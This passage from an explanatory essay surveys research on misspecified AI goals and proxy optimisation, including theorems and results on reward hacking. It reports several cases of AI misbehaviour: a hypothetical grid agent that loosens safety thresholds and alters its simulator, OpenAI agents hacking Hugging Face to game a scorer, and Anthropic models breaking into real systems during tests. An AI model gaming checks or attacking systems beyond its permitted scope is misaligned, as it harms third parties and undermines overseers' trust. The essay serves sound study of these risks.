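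The second condition usually holds when people want a balance. But if a unit of revenue were always worth twice as much as a unit of well-being and always took the same resources to produce, a system that maximised revenue could keep sacrificing well-being and the designer would benefit every time.

### Limiting impact and updating the goal

One remedy is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute as it is. If the robot also values the remaining attributes as the person does, any gain in its score is a gain for the person. But this restriction can leave the robot with no way to raise its score. In the example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement are as high as the other two units allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large set of unlisted things.

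Another remedy is for the person to update the goal at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because before the first update the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider a robot that reduces an attribute omitted from its goal only when this helps to increase one that is included. They prove that if the goal consists of the most sensitive attributes, small enough changes will benefit the person.

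The designer then has to update the goal before the system goes too far. In the example, the system is right to increase revenue and engagement at first, but only until they reach 5. A designer who checks at that point can stop the system with a utility of 20. If the system finishes before the next check, the designer gets a utility of 14.14.

The two remedies work best together. At each update, the designer can give the system the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and have it hold the others fixed. The system might first balance revenue against diversity, which moves both to 5 and raises the designer's utility from 16 to 18. It would then do the same with engagement and well-being, raising utility to 20, the maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best state whenever the utility function and the resource limit have suitable shapes. The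 system must not obstruct the updates, and the designer has to know which attributes currently matter most. For example, an owner who has never heard of lead wouldn't know that the robot's goal needs updating.

### When a goal includes everything with the wrong weights

People often use a simple measure in place of something they value, such as test scores for education or step counts for health. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth discusses when maximising such a measure does harm. He has also criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model for considering only goals that omit some of the attributes people value. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) respond by studying goals that include every attribute but weigh them differently than people do.

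If the content system gives diversity and well-being a tenth of the weight it gives revenue and engagement, it will settle at about 7.04 each for revenue and engagement and 0.70 each for diversity and well-being. The designer's utility is then about 15.5, still below the starting value of 16. With half the weight instead of a tenth, the designer's utility is about 19. Including an attribute in the system's objective therefore protects it only if its weight is large enough.

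Cross and colleagues prove this more generally. For any state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, some goal that values every attribute will lead an agent to that state, or as close to it as possible. For example, an agent running a restaurant that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

How much harm a wrong goal does also depends on how effectively the agent pursues it. In another of their examples, an agent controls two switches on a railway. People assign 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one of them, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three options but assigns 1 to the crash. One way to model its optimising power k is to let it choose each option x with a probability that depends on its own value g(x):

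P(x) ∝ exp(k · g(x))

With k = 0, the agent chooses at random and causes a crash 25% of the time. The crash rate rises to 31% with k = 1, 70% with k = 10 and 99% with k = 50, although the agent's values never change.

Cross and colleagues suggest designs that optimise less, such as a quantiliser, which picks at random from a top fraction of its options. Suppose an agent has a thousand options and wrongly ranks a disastrous one first. A maximiser will choose it every time, while a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth will choose it one time in a hundred on average. This is much safer, but may still be too risky if the disaster is irreversible.

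Cross and colleagues also prove that when the world's states vary continuously, an agent's goal can match human values arbitrarily closely overall and still be catastrophic. They construct such a goal by taking human values and adding a very narrow peak at the worst possible state. They acknowledge that this goal is not especially natural, and their result gives no estimate of how likely training is to produce one like it.

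### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies goals that seem reasonable because they fit what usually happens. In a traffic simulator, an agent controls a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards the agent for a high average speed, which normally goes with short commutes. The agent learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data about ordinary traffic wouldn't reveal the problem.

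Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy reward counts as correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that the base policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy. They prove that

G_true ≥ (1/r) · (G_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

G_true and G_proxy are the new policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the situations it visits, and rises sharply when the agent spends time in situations that were rare under the base policy.

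Suppose a ramp is blocked 1% of the time in ordinary traffic and 50% of the time after optimisation. Then χ² is about 24. If r is 0.8, the agent has to raise its speed score by about 3 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in commutes. If ramps were never blocked in ordinary traffic, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The theorem suggests training an agent on the proxy with a penalty for visiting unusual situations. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) in four of the experiments.

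| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model's answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks, but in the pandemic task it also prevented most of the possible improvement. These results use the penalty strength that worked best for each task. A developer who can't measure the true reward would find it harder to choose the right strength.

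Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but theirs compares the probabilities of individual actions rather than the situations they lead to. In the insulin task, an agent can give slightly less insulin each time and stay close to the base policy by that measure, while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but the difference could matter for an agent that takes many steps.

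Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This resembles minimax regret, except that the adversary chooses the reward instead of the level. Their bound is

G_true ≥ r · G_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G_proxy²)

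This bound becomes positive at the same point as the earlier one, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement in any additional cases, but it does limit the possible loss more tightly. If the agent that blocks ramps raises its speed score by only 1 standard deviation, the earlier bound allows commutes to worsen by 2.4 standard deviations and the new one by 2.1. In experiments, the agents Liu and colleagues trained also did better in the worst case than those trained with the earlier penalty.

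Both theorems compare different behaviours in the same environment, so they cover shifts that an agent causes by acting strangely. They don't cover the case where lead enters the owner's water. There the robot goes on filling clear glasses as before, and a penalty for unusual behaviour would only encourage it to continue.

In a real evaluation in July 2026, a high score would also have failed to indicate skill at the assigned tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheats.

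### Narrow and open-ended tasks

A participant in an online discussion of AI alignment argued that some tasks are safe even for an AI that generalises very differently from people. These include playing Go, probably proving mathematical theorems, and perhaps much of engineering. For sufficiently general and open-ended tasks, however, the participant thought that an AI must learn human representations in order to generalise as people do. Otherwise it could cause a catastrophe by mistake, even while trying to help. The only exception would be an open-ended task that people could divide into narrow ones.

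This fits Cheung's example of AlphaGo, but a commenter in the same discussion questioned whether open-ended tasks require human-like generalisation. An AI can avoid doing harm in new conditions without knowing what a person would do there. For example, a robot that serves water only after a full laboratory test won't give its owner water contaminated with lead, whatever concepts it uses. The commenter also suggested that subtle, well-meant mistakes are rarely catastrophic. Their typical exception was accidentally starting a nuclear war, but human-like generalisation doesn't protect especially well against that, since people could make the same mistake.

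The reply makes a strong case that an AI can be safe without resembling people. But the AI still has to know when to be cautious. The robot without the concept of safety has no reason to ask for a laboratory test, and a robot that refused every unfamiliar task would be useless for open-ended work. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether an AI can recognise dangerous actions without using human concepts.

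Engineering tasks that seem narrow may also be unsafe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its company rewards it for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and it changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

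Marklund and colleagues argue that in cases like this the danger comes from competence. An incompetent agent would probably never get a change to the software accepted. If the company forbade these two tricks, a capable agent might find others, and there are too many to list in advance. The researchers prove that under certain conditions, a safe goal would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do some good with a goal that contains very little of this information.

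Marklund and colleagues' estimate of the information needed depends on how far an agent can generalise. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and they argue that the amount of information needed would still be prohibitive. An AI that understood why people want a reliable grid might rule out many of the tricks at once, but it would also have to care about that purpose.

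A task's subject is therefore a poor guide to whether the task is narrow enough to be safe. Unlike a game of Go, the grid agent's work affects everyone who uses electricity, and its reward only approximates what the company wants.

### False beliefs in security tests

In some security tests, an AI model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. This task seems narrow as long as the machines are part of a closed exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models could reach machines outside the exercise. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environments. Across six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models broke into real systems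 belonging to three organisations.

For most of its run, an internal research model believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. When it found evidence that its target was unconnected to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped. The mistaken robot would do the same if it learned about the lead, so the model's behavior suggests a wrong belief rather than a wrong goal. Even so, Anthropic thinks the model should have stopped sooner.

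Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet and reasoned that, if so, its plan would be unacceptable. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. Its actions affected 15 real systems. Here too a false belief seems to have caused the behavior, but an agent that cares about real harm doesn't need to be certain the harm is real before it stops. With the kitchen robot's utilities, for example, filling a glass is wrong once the chance of lead exceeds one in eleven. The model may have been too confident that it was in a simulation, or given too little weight to the harm it would cause if it was wrong.

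Claude Opus 4.7 is the hardest case to classify. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the system it was attacking was real and continued, so a belief that the system was simulated can't explain what it did after that. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to another false belief, that the real system was part of the challenge, but reports such reasoning in only two of the four runs. The behaviour would also fit an agent that wanted to complete the task whether or not it harmed a real company.

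Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, but it warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. When it published this account, it was still discussing an independent review with METR.

Nobody corrected the models' mistakes as they happened. The earliest incidents took place in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led it to check its own records. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed the break-in.
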